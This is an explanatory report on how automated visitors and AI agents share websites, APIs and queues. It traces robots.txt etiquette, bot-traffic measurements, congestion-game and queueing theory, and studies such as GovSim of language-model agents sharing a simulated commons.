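# How AI agents should share websites, APIs, queues and markets

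## The rules automated visitors have followed, written and unwritten

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses a series of actions to carry out a task for someone. Many of those actions use a third party's computers, such as when an agent loads a shop's product page, calls a weather service, joins a booking queue or places an order. Other people use the same computers at the same time, and how well the service works for each person depends partly on how the others behave.

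An agent that reads a small site at one request a second looks polite on its own. But if 10,000 people use the same product on that site at the same moment, the site gets 10,000 requests a second. Every copy of the agent behaves the same way, so someone who audits a single copy's log will find nothing wrong.

The site in this example is a *shared resource*, meaning anything that many parties use and that each can degrade for the rest. An API quota, a queue, a reviewer's time and a market's order system are also shared resources. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which programs request data or actions directly. The *host* is whoever runs the resource and bears its costs. The *user* is the person an agent acts for, and the *operator* is the company or person that runs the agent or a whole fleet of them. The example has 10,000 users and one operator, and on the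 agents' side only the operator can know the total.

A *written limit* is a restriction that the host has stated where an operator or an agent can find it, such as a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time), a clause in the terms of service, or a line in a file. Some written limits have technical or legal force, and others are only requests. An *unwritten norm* is an expectation about fair use that hosts and other users rely on but that is not stated in any rule, limit or contract. For example, the owner of a small site who has never set a rate limit still counts on visitors not to fetch pages as fast as a machine can.

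### Four kinds of client

Automated visitors differ in who sets them going, and that determines how their numbers grow.

| Client | Who directs it | Purpose | What its volume depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | The operator, on its own schedule | Filling a search index or a training collection | The size of the web and how fresh the operator wants its copy |
| User-triggered fetcher | A user who has just asked an AI service a question | Supplying pages for one answer | How many questions users ask |
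| Browser agent | A user who has handed over a task | Searching, comparing, filling in forms and buying, often while logged in as the user | How many tasks users delegate and how many steps each takes |
| Agent calling an API | A user, or a developer's program | Getting data or taking actions without a web page | How many tasks there are and how many calls the model makes for each |

Crawlers send by far the most requests. The bot-detection company DataDome counted 5.3 billion requests on its network in three months from Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects training material, and 3.75 billion from Meta-WebIndexer, which keeps an index for Meta's assistant (*The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026*, 2026). It also recorded requests from ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher that loads live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question that needs them.

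Browser agents send much less traffic, but one of their requests can submit a form or complete a purchase. Meta's personal agent Muse uses a browser on a cloud virtual machine. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Muse's traffic rose and fell over the day as human activity does, and that 8.9% of sampled requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, carts and forms. Forms received 81% of those sensitive-page requests.

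DataDome's best evidence on agents that call tools directly is traffic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. This traffic peaked near 500,000 requests a day in the second quarter of 2026. About four fifths of the requests only opened a connection or listed what a server offered, so these clients put load on a server before they do any work there.

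One company often runs several bots at once. Akamai, a content delivery company, sees four main OpenAI bots on its network, with different jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon give their training, search and fetching bots separate names, so a host can admit one and refuse another. Pogorelec points out that these controls miss agents that work through an ordinary browser without using a bot's name.

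### From rapid-fire robots to RFC 9309

The first etiquette for automated visitors came from Martijn Koster, who ran a web server that robots (the early word for crawlers) kept visiting. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked robot authors to consider whether they needed a robot at all. If they did, he asked them to name it, attach an email address, stay at the keyboard while it ran, and choose hours when the server was quiet. He considered one document a minute a lot better than one a second, and one every five minutes better still. He also asked authors not to go around barriers that people had put up, and to publish their results in return for using other people's machines.

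By that standard, the agent making one request a second is already rude on its own. Koster's examples of bad conduct include a copy of Fish Search, an add-on for the Mosaic browser, that fetched 25 documents in under a minute. In *Robots in the Web*, Koster (1995) describes simulating 20 simultaneous retrievals from a server on a Sun workstation, which became very slow within minutes. The week he wrote that paper, a robot crashed the site's server with 170 consecutive requests. Servers can now handle far more than this. David Eichmann, who ran an early crawler at the University of Houston, stated the same norm in a way that has lasted better. In *Ethical Web Agents*, he asked for a pace that suits the capacity of the server and of the network between it and the agent. This is hard to follow because a visitor usually cannot see that capacity from outside.

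Under etiquette alone, a host also had no way to tell a robot to keep out. Most robot authors on a mailing list agreed on one by 30 June 1994, and Koster wrote it up in The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). The document lists the incidents that prompted the standard, in which robots swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, wandered into endless trees of generated pages, and set off scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. The solution was a plain text file at /robots.txt, where a robot could read the host's whole policy with one request. Each record names one or more robots and lists the paths they should not fetch, and an asterisk covers every robot the host has not named.

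Koster acknowledged that the standard was "not enforced by anybody", but at first it worked anyway. In the announcement to a mailing list three days later, Koster (1994), in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, said that most robots in operation already used it or that their authors had promised they soon would, and the 1995 paper describes considerable public pressure to comply. There were few people to persuade. Eichmann counted twenty-odd documented crawlers, and Koster kept a public list of them, so an author who misbehaved was fairly easy to find and embarrass.

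Koster and Eichmann both saw that robots working for one person were a separate case. Koster thought the most dangerous thing about them was "the sheer number of possible users", the same problem that this report's opening example shows three decades later. Koster argued that nobody should distribute such robots to end users, and by 1995 some robot developers had agreed to cancel releases. Eichmann correctly assumed that nobody could prevent their spread, and proposed duties for them instead. Service agents, which build something for the public, and user agents, which serve an individual, should both identify themselves and moderate their pace. Service agents should also respect the constraints that server operators place on them. Eichmann's list for user agents omits that duty, but says they should ask hosts sensible questions and cause no unexpected consequences. Eichmann does not explain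 the omission, and it may not have been deliberate, but it concerns the question now in dispute, which is whether a program acting for one person has to follow rules that hosts wrote for crawlers.

The robots.txt file remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309. Koster wrote the text with three Google employees. The standard adds an explicit "allow" rule. When rules conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longest matching path. A crawler may fetch anything if the server reports that robots.txt doesn't exist, but must treat the whole site as off limits if a server error prevents it from reading the file.

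The robots.txt standard often uses the word "must", but only to describe what a conforming crawler does, and operators can choose whether their crawlers conform. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules. A draft from three months earlier, IETF's *REP* (2022), used the firmer phrase "expected to obey". Both versions state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A host who wants to control access needs a password or some other security measure, since listing a private path in robots.txt makes it public without protecting it. Any liability for ignoring a site's wishes comes from other law, such as computer-access statutes, contract and trespass.

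It is less clear which programs the standard covers than how binding it is. The 1994 text covers programs that traverse many pages by following links, which excludes a fetcher that loads one page to answer one question. RFC 9309 describes crawlers more broadly as automated clients, with search engines as its example. An operator can therefore cite the 1994 text to exempt a fetcher from the standard, even if a host cites RFC 9309 to argue that it should comply.

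According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), hosts before 2024 relied on voluntary compliance with robots.txt, backed by detection. They spotted automated clients by their declared names, the reputation of their network addresses, and request rates no human could reach. Browser agents are harder to detect because they look much like people. The paper argues that hosts should generally admit them, because a user who is entitled to a service may use it through a delegate, and the delegate claims no new entitlement. That is a good argument for admitting agents, but it does little for the small site in the opening example, where all 10,000 users may be entitled to read the pages. For such cases, the paper's principle of proportional restriction lets a host limit agents to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means available.

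### The search bargain

Koster's request that robot authors give something back grew into the main economic arrangement of the open web. Sites let search engines copy their pages, and search engines sent them visitors, who saw advertisements or bought things. No protocol or contract set this out. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) calls it an unwritten bargain and collects the public measurements of how it has held up.

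The most direct measure is the crawl-to-refer ratio published by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for more than 20% of the web. It divides the number of HTML pages a platform's crawlers request from sites by the number of page visits the platform sends back. Google's ratio is near five. Anthropic's was 286,000 in January 2025 and 38,000 that July, and it fell below 2,000 in July 2026 as the company split its traffic among separate agents. In mid-2026, OpenAI's ratio was in the high hundreds and Perplexity's was near 190. Chowdhury cautions that each ratio holds only for its own time window, that visits from phone apps often arrive without a label showing where they came from (which makes the imbalance look worse than it is), and that Cloudflare sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Even so, missing labels are unlikely to explain a ratio of hundreds to one.

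Much of the gap exists because crawlers that collect training data are not designed to send visitors back to the sites they crawl. Training accounted for 79% of requests from the AI crawlers that Cloudflare classified in July 2025. Search is also sending fewer visitors back. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

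User-triggered fetchers have a better record than crawlers of sending visitors to sites. DataDome found that ChatGPT-User made 6% fewer requests in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, while people using ChatGPT clicked through to sites 17% more often. Meta's two crawlers made 9.1 billion requests in the same quarter and sent sites almost no visitors. A host who treats all AI traffic alike will therefore misjudge some of it.

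Hosts can do little to renegotiate terms with crawlers through robots.txt. They can allow or disallow a named client on a path, but the format has no field for price, purpose or rate. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI products, so a site cannot refuse the AI use without risking its place in search. Some of the terms between sites and automated visitors are now being written into default settings. Chowdhury describes a Cloudflare policy, due to start on September 15, 2026, that blocks training crawlers and agents from pages with advertising on every newly added site unless the owner opts out.

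### How much of the traffic is automated

Cloudflare estimated that bots made up about 20% of internet traffic before generative AI, according to HWSW's *Cloudflare* (2026). In June 2026 the company reported that 57.5% of requests for web content came from automated clients. It had not expected bots to overtake people until 2027 (Tyson, *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, 2026).

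Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. Cloudflare's figure covers requests for HTML pages. The security firm Imperva counts every request, including API calls, and got 53% for 2025. Fastly, another network company, put bots at only 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026), but an earlier Fastly estimate was 49%. These firms see only their own customers' traffic, and most of them sell protection against bots. They are probably right about the direction of change, but a difference of a few points between two of them means very little.

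Figures for AI traffic alone are lower. The data company 51Degrees examined more than 3 billion website visits in the year to May 2026 and attributed 13% of sessions to AI companies' bots, up from 8% a year before. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, explains that the count leaves out Google's search crawler, because nobody outside Google can tell which of its visits serve AI. It also misses scrapers that pass as human visitors.

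DataDome counted nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the previous quarter. Meta's two crawlers made 49.7% of them. The total averages about 3,100 requests a second across all of DataDome's customers, less than a third of what the 10,000 users in the opening example send to one site.

DataDome's reports count training crawlers as AI agents. Browser agents make up a very small part of the traffic, but their requests rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, when Muse became fully available. HUMAN Security, a competitor, counts training crawlers separately and reserves "agentic AI" for systems that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by this narrower definition, Muse alone made 59% of agent requests in October 2026, and that 85% of agent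 requests went to product and search pages. Meta leads both companies' tables, but with different programs that do different things.

The same confusion surrounds the most widely repeated number in this area, that AI agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year. It comes from HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), published in March, which compares 2025 with 2024 among the firm's own customers. Fortune (2026) credits HUMAN Security correctly, but Mitchell (2026), in *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online. Here's What That Means*, credits Cloudflare. The growth is roughly eightyfold, from a base that HUMAN describes as very low. In December 2025, at the end of the period measured, agents and agentic browsers made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, and training crawlers made up 74%.

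## Why many reasonable agents can overload one service

An agent acts reasonably when it fetches data for its user from whichever source answers fastest. But when many agents do this, the fastest source slows under the load until it is hardly faster than the alternatives, and its users wait longer than they need to. This happens because each agent considers its own delay but not the delay it adds for others. Game theory and queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) show how large the extra delay can get and what reduces it.

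### Congestion games

The standard model is the *congestion game*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. It has a set of players and a set of resources. Each player picks one option from its own list, and an option is either a single resource or several used together. Each resource r has a delay function d_r(k), the delay for each user of r when k players use it. A player's total delay is the sum of the delays on the resources it picked. The delay on a resource depends only on the number of users, so one player slows the others as much as any other player would.

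A *Nash equilibrium* is an arrangement in which no player can lower its own cost by switching alone. It is *pure* if every player settles on one option instead of choosing at random. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium, but Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has one. The proof rests on a single number called the potential:

Φ = the sum, over all resources r, of d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)

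Here n_r is the number of players using r. Suppose a player leaves resource r for resource s. The sum for r loses its last term, d_r(n_r), which is the player's old delay, and the sum for s gains the term d_s(n_s + 1), which is the player's new delay. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the player's delay, so any move that reduces the player's delay also lowers the potential. With bundles of resources, the same thing happens term by term. Because the number of possible arrangements is finite, players who move one at a time must eventually run out of improving moves, and the arrangement they reach is a pure equilibrium.

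Suppose ten agents need the same data. Each can call a shared API, whose delay equals the number of agents using it, or use a private mirror (its own copy of the data), whose delay is always 10.

| Agents on the API | Delay on the API | Total delay of all ten | Potential | Would anyone switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 55 | No |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 55 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 84 | 56 | Yes, from a mirror to the API |
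| 5 | 5 | 75 | 65 | Yes, from a mirror to the API |
| 0 | none | 100 | 100 | Yes, from a mirror to the API |

When all ten agents use the API, an agent that switched to its mirror would still wait 10, so none has a reason to leave. Nine on the API is also an equilibrium, because the agent on its mirror would still wait 10 if it came back. Total delay is lowest with five agents on the API and five on mirrors, but agents following their own interest won't keep to that split. A sixth agent that joins the API cuts its own delay from 10 to 6 and adds 1 to the delay of each of the five already there, so it gains 4 while they lose 5 between them.

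The total delay depends heavily on who makes the choice. A company that ran all ten agents and wanted the lowest total would put five on the API. If two companies ran five agents each, and each minimised the total delay of its own five, they would put six or seven on the API between them, for a total of 76 or 79. Most of the loss in this example comes from leaving the choice to individual agents, which an operator can avoid by planning for its whole fleet. But the operator would still count only its own users' delays, and not those of other visitors, such as people using ordinary browsers on a small site.

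### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In the ten-agent example it is 100/75, or 4/3. The same ratio for the better equilibrium is 91/75, or about 1.21, but this advantage shrinks as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents and a mirror delay of 100, the two equilibria have total delays of 10,000 and 9,901, and the lowest possible total is 7,500.

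The ratio of 4/3 is easiest to derive with a very large number of agents, each adding almost nothing to the load. Let x be the share of agents using the API, and measure delay so that the mirror's is 1 and the API's is x. The average delay is then x·x + (1 − x), or x² − x + 1. At equilibrium every agent uses the API, so x = 1 and the average delay is 1. The lowest possible average is 3/4, at x = 1/2, and dividing 1 by 3/4 gives 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) traces this example to the economist Pigou.

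*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that in any network with very many small players and linear delays (a constant plus a multiple of the load), total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. Roughgarden showed that two parallel links are enough to reach this limit, so the worst case is no worse in a complicated network than in a simple one.

When each player is large enough to affect the delay by itself, the bound is higher. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved that it is 5/2 for linear delays and gave a three-player game that reaches it. In a server version of that game, each of three agents has a main server and a spare, and the delay on every server equals its number of users. An agent can use its own two servers, or it can use the other two agents' main servers and the next agent's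 spare. If all three use their own servers, each has a delay of 1 + 1 = 2. If all three choose the other plan, every main server has two users and every spare has one, so each agent's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that then switched back would be the third user of its main server and the second user of its spare, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. No agent gains by switching, so all three keep waiting two and a half times as long as necessary.

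When the delay on each resource equals its number of users, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total. To prove this, let a be the number of players on a resource at equilibrium and b the number on it in the best arrangement. At equilibrium, no player gains by switching to the resources it uses in the best arrangement, where it would find at most a + 1 users on each. Summing over all players, the equilibrium total E is at most the sum of b(a + 1) over the resources. For whole numbers, b(a + 1) is never more than a²/3 + 5b²/3. The a² terms add up to E and the b² terms to the best total B, so E ≤ E/3 + 5B/3, which gives E ≤ 5B/2.

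Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, independently found the same ratio of 2.5 and showed that it rises to 2.618 if some players bring more load than others. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) showed in a companion paper, *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, that even the best equilibrium of a linear game can have a total cost nearly 1.58 times the minimum, though never more than 1.6 times.

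These ratios are for totals, and a total can look good while one user does very badly. In one of the games Christodoulou and Koutsoupias constructed to show this, one of 91 players has to use ten particular servers. Each of the other 90 can use ten servers of its own, or just one of the first player's ten. If the 90 spread evenly over the first player's servers, each of them has a delay of 10, the same as on its own servers, so this is an equilibrium. The total delay is only about 10% higher than if the 90 had used their own servers (1,000 instead of 910), but the first player's delay is 100 instead of 10. A host that monitors only the average response time would see just the 10% increase.

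### Delay near capacity

Linear delays are a mild case, because the price of anarchy rises as the delay function gets steeper. Roughgarden calculated a worst case of about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 1.90 for cubic ones, and the worst case grows without limit as the power increases. Delay rises even more steeply at a server that is nearly full.

The simplest model of a queue has one server, requests that arrive at random and independently of each other, and service times that vary randomly around an average. *To Queue or Not to Queue*, a book by Hassin and Haviv on how people behave in queues, gives the mean time a request spends in such a system, waiting and service together, as

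1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in requests per second. The table applies the formula to a server that can handle 100 requests a second.

| Arrivals per second | Mean time per request | Mean number of requests in the system | Delay that one extra request causes for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 s | 4 | 0.2 s |
| 95 | 0.2 s | 19 | 3.8 s |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 | 99 s |

The last column comes from differentiating the total time that all requests spend in the system. At 80 arrivals a second, an extra request waits 0.05 seconds and delays other users' requests by a total of 0.2 seconds. At 99, it waits one second and delays the others by a total of 99 seconds. An agent that judges a server by its own response time sees only a small part of the delay it causes, and that part shrinks as the server gets busier. At 100 arrivals a second, the formula no longer applies because the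 queue keeps growing.

Roughgarden's worst case for delays of this kind depends on how close total traffic is to the capacity of the smallest server. If that capacity is 100, the price of anarchy can reach 1.6 with traffic of 80, 2.7 with 95 and 5.5 with 99. So agents that choose their own servers do limited damage until traffic gets close to that capacity.

Waits at real servers can be longer than the formula suggests. It assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents that react to the same news or run on the same schedule send them in bursts. For first-come, first-served queues, Hassin and Haviv give a more general formula in which waiting grows with the average of the *squared* service time. A few slow database searches among many quick page loads therefore lengthen the queue even if the average amount of work per request stays the same. Clients use rate control algorithms to slow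 down as a server fills up, partly because they can't tell its remaining capacity from a single response.

### Naor's queue

Besides choosing between services, agents can decide whether to join a queue at all. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) models people who arrive at a queue, see how long it is, and either join or leave with nothing. Everyone who joins gets the same reward from being served and pays the same cost for each minute spent in the system. Let v be the number of average service times a person can spend there before the total cost equals the reward. A new arrival who finds i people in the system expects to be there for i + 1 average service times, so they join if i + 1 is no more than v.

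Under this rule, people join at the same queue length whether the next person will arrive in a second or in an hour, and Naor thought that this alone cast serious doubt on the rule. In a first-come, first-served queue, someone who joins doesn't delay the people in front, only those who arrive later.

If v is 10 and people arrive exactly as fast as the server can handle them, they keep joining until ten are in the system. The group would do better by turning more people away. In Naor's table, the best limit for the group is four, or two if people arrive twice as fast. At the slower arrival rate, a limit of ten keeps the server busy 10/11 of the time, with five people in the system on average. Half of the greatest reward the server could produce is lost to waiting, and about 41% is left. With a limit of four, the server is busy only 80% of the time, but just 20% is lost to waiting, which leaves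 60%.

A toll on joining can lower the limit. Measured in units of the cost of waiting through one service time, the reward here is worth 10, and Naor's formula gives a toll of more than 5 and at most 6. The person who would be fifth in the system expects to spend 5 on waiting, which is more than the reward left after the toll. The fourth expects to spend 4, which the remaining reward still covers. The toll is not a loss to society if whoever collects it puts the money to good use. A cap on the length of the queue has the same effect, though Naor warned that a host would have to explain it carefully because it seems to contradict common sense. In the ten-agent game, a charge worth between 4 and 5 units of delay would likewise leave exactly five agents on the API.

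A host that wants as much revenue as possible will charge too much. In the same example, the toll that maximizes its revenue is 8, which cuts the queue to two. The group, including the host, still gets about 57% of the possible reward, which is more than it gets with no toll. According to *Social and Monopoly Optimization in Observable Queues*, studies of various queues other than Naor's simple one have found the same ordering, in which a monopolist allows the shortest queue and self-interested customers the longest.

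Whether a toll is worth the work of building a system to collect it depends on how heavy demand is. In *The Price of Anarchy in the Markovian Single Server Queue*, Gilboa-Freedman, Hassin and Kerner found that the ratio of the group's best result to the result of self-interest stays below 1.5 as long as arrivals are under about 98% of capacity, rises to as much as 2 when they equal capacity, and has no upper limit beyond that. Under heavy enough demand in the example with v = 10, the system always holds ten people, and everyone who joins waits exactly as long as the reward is worth, so nobody gains anything. A host with spare capacity can probably do without a toll, but one that runs a popular ticket sale cannot rely on people to stay away.

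### When every agent reasons alike

The proof that a congestion game reaches a stable state assumes that players move one at a time. Suppose ten agents can each use either of two identical APIs, and all ten start on the first. If they move in turn, five of them leave and everyone is better off. If they all check at the same moment, they all see that the second API is empty and move there, then all move back at the next check.

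The *El Farol problem*, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe, involves the same difficulty. Suppose 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if no more than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other and know only how many came in past weeks. If everyone uses the same method to predict attendance and it predicts fewer than 60, everyone goes and the prediction is wrong. If it predicts more than 60, everyone stays at home and the prediction is wrong again. A better method won't help as long as everyone uses it.

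Copies of one model are very prone to overloading a service together because they have the same weights and often the same instructions from the same operator. When they read the same status page, they tend to reach the same conclusion. Language models generate text with some randomness, but if the model finds one action clearly better, nearly every copy will still choose it.

Choosing at random would help agents avoid overloading a service. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, an El Farol experiment with language models, Mori and Johnson (2026) point out that identical agents are safe if each one independently decides at random whether to go, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The trouble comes when agents apply the same deterministic reasoning to the same history, because their choices are then correlated. If 100 people each go to a bar with a capacity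 of 60 with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. The bar is over its limit on nearly half the nights, but usually by only a few people. If they go with probability 0.5, it is over the limit on fewer than 2% of nights, but has about ten empty places on average.

Even a modest correlation between agents' choices makes attendance much less predictable. If each of n agents goes with probability p, and the correlation between any two choices is c, the variance of attendance is n·p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)c). For 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 5 to 16. Independent choices average out in large groups, but correlated ones do not, so for 10,000 agents the same correlation raises it from 49 to about 1,550. A host who expects steady attendance from a large group is relying on its members to choose independently, which ten thousand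 copies of one agent may not do.

Randomising has two weaknesses as a norm. First, an agent needs to know how many others there are to choose the right probability, and usually only the operator could tell it. Second, randomising takes restraint, because an agent can do better by going every time. Suppose four agents compete for two places and three of them toss fair coins to decide whether to go. If the fourth goes, it finds room half the time. In Mori and Johnson's game, an agent that stays away scores only if the others overfill the places, which here means all three must go, and that happens one time in eight. So the fourth agent does best to go every time. The others have the same incentive, so agents will stop randomising unless something else keeps them doing it.

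### When repeated play sustains restraint

Agents that expect to meet again have one reason to keep such an agreement. Suppose the ten agents from the first example face the same choice every day and agree to take turns, with five using the API one day and the other five the next. Each then waits 5 and 10 on alternate days, an average of 7.5. An agent that uses the API on a day when it should use its mirror waits 6 instead of 10, saving 4. If the others respond by abandoning turns for good, and all ten use the API every day, each waits 10. The agent that cheated then waits 5 longer on each day that would have been its turn, starting the next day.

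Let δ be the probability that there is another day after this one. The expected loss is 5δ + 5δ³ + 5δ⁵ + …, which equals 5δ/(1 − δ²). Taking turns is in everyone's interest if this loss is at least 4, which requires δ to be about 0.55 or more. The threat is believable because everyone using the API is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by leaving it alone. The general result is called the folk theorem. It says that players who care enough about the future can sustain many kinds of cooperation that would fail if they interacted only once.

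The threat of punishment also works only if the other agents notice cheating. If δ is 0.9, the expected loss from being caught is about 24, so an agent loses more than it gains by cheating as long as the others notice roughly one case in six. This is easy in a group of ten, because the agents can see that six of them are using an API meant for five, even if they don't know who cheated. Among 10,000 agents, one extra request can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. The others could punish whenever total use is high, but then a few randomly busy days would trigger a punishment that falls on everyone, including those who kept to their turns.

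A large group therefore needs penalties aimed at the offender, such as refusing it service, and these require a lasting identity. If a blocked client can come back under a new name freely and immediately, it loses nothing by being caught. It helps to require, for example, a deposit or a slow registration for each new name, because the offender then loses at least that money or time whenever it is blocked. In the example, this loss would have to exceed the 4 units that one act of cheating saves.

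Free entry can also undo restraint, even when no agent breaks a promise. Ten agents that take turns keep the delay on the API at 5. Outsiders whose own alternative takes 10 join because the API is faster, and five newcomers are enough to push the delay back up to 10. The original ten still spend every other day on their mirrors but no longer benefit from doing so. Long-lived arrangements for sharing fisheries and irrigation water, like those the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, usually have a clear boundary between members and outsiders.

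This may be why etiquette worked for the robots of 1994, whose developers were few, easy to identify and likely to keep using the same web. An agent installed today for one errand, which visits a site through an ordinary browser and never returns, meets none of these conditions. Its operator may well meet them, since a large AI company will send traffic to the same sites for years and has a reputation to lose. Norms that hosts can enforce against named operators are more likely to work than norms addressed to individual agents.

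### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations treat all users as alike. But one request may be for an urgent medical appointment and the next for a price comparison that could wait until midnight, and a rule that minimises total delay treats them the same. A toll sorts users by what they are willing to pay, which depends on their money as well as their need. Differences between users also make it harder to predict what toll a host will set. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that when customers value their time differently, the toll that brings in the most revenue can be above, below or equal to the one that is best overall.

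Users also differ in how quickly they adapt. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated commuters who learn routes by trial and error at different speeds, including on a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro. New connections could make the network both more efficient and more unequal, because the fast learners took up the new routes before the others had adjusted. An agent that checks for openings every minute has a similar advantage over a person who checks once a day.

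Players in a congestion game know the delay functions, but an agent visiting a website usually doesn't know the site's capacity or current load. In *Queues with inspection cost* (2025), each arrival can join without looking, leave without looking, or inspect the length of the queue and then decide. The paper's examples of inspection costs include the time a website takes to load. For an agent, the check is often another request to the same server, so thousands of agents checking whether a site is busy can add to its load. Hassin and Haviv note that better information can also lead to a new equilibrium in which everyone is worse off.

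Finally, the models hold the rules fixed while the players respond to them, but a host can change prices, limits, capacity and what visitors see. Some changes meant as improvements make things worse, as in Braess's paradox, which Roughgarden and Tardos describe. Two routes each have one stretch with a fixed delay of 1 unit of time and one whose delay equals the share of traffic on it. Traffic splits evenly between the routes, so every trip takes 1.5 units. Someone then adds a link with no delay between the two congestible stretches. Every driver now has reason to use both stretches, and every trip takes 2 units.

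A host who controls the whole design can do much better than this. *Optimal Queue Design* (2023) derives the best policy for a host who decides who may enter, in what order to serve them and what to tell them. Under a mild condition, the host should admit people until the queue reaches a certain length, never remove anyone, serve them in order of arrival, and tell them nothing beyond a recommendation to join or stay. That policy may be hard to maintain against a large operator, whose agents could compare their waiting times and work out what the host withheld.

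## How language-model agents behave when a resource is scarce

Game theory predicts what self-interested players will do, but language models learn from human writing and may behave differently. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by having small groups of agents share a simulated fishery, bar, road network or energy store. Some groups exhausted the resource in the first round, and others preserved it until the experiment ended.

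### GovSim and "what if everyone did this?"

Much of this work builds on the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one model play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, ten per agent, indefinitely. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses. Each agent's reward is its own catch, and the instructions encourage neither greed nor cooperation. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

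Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version and counted how often the resource lasted all 12 months. It did so in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4-turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 6.7% with GPT-4. The resource never lasted the year with the other eight models in the main comparison, and most usually exhausted it in the first month.

Many of the models had trouble with the arithmetic. In separate test questions, none chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time when deciding alone. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable level also kept the resource going longer. Discussion also helped, and overuse rose by about 22% when the four best models had to go without it.

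Another prompt used *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. It added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would shrink next month. The simulation calculated that amount from the current sustainable level. With this prompt, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected an average of 29 more units.

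That sentence asks the agent to imagine everyone doing the same, but it also supplies the number that the models struggled to calculate. The improvement may owe more to the number than to the moral reasoning. Two reproduction studies fit this reading. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025) found that older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better with limits they had to infer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) found that large models could cooperate with or without the universalisation prompt. An operator who knows a host's limit should therefore put the figure in the agent's instructions rather than rely on a general appeal to consider others.

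### Newer models with plenty and with too little

Newer models can appear very good at sustaining a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave four agents a pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, up to a limit of $120. When all four had equal powers, groups of GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs. But this game makes restraint easier than GovSim does, because it also rewards agents for what they leave in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 earns 1 point but loses 0.75, its quarter share of the $3 it would have left, so overuse gains it very little.

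Agents did worse in a harder version of the fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs in each condition. Each of five agents needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and it leaves the game for good when they run out. A full lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs 35, yet 52.5% of groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, 75% of groups succeeded. That improvement could be due to chance after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

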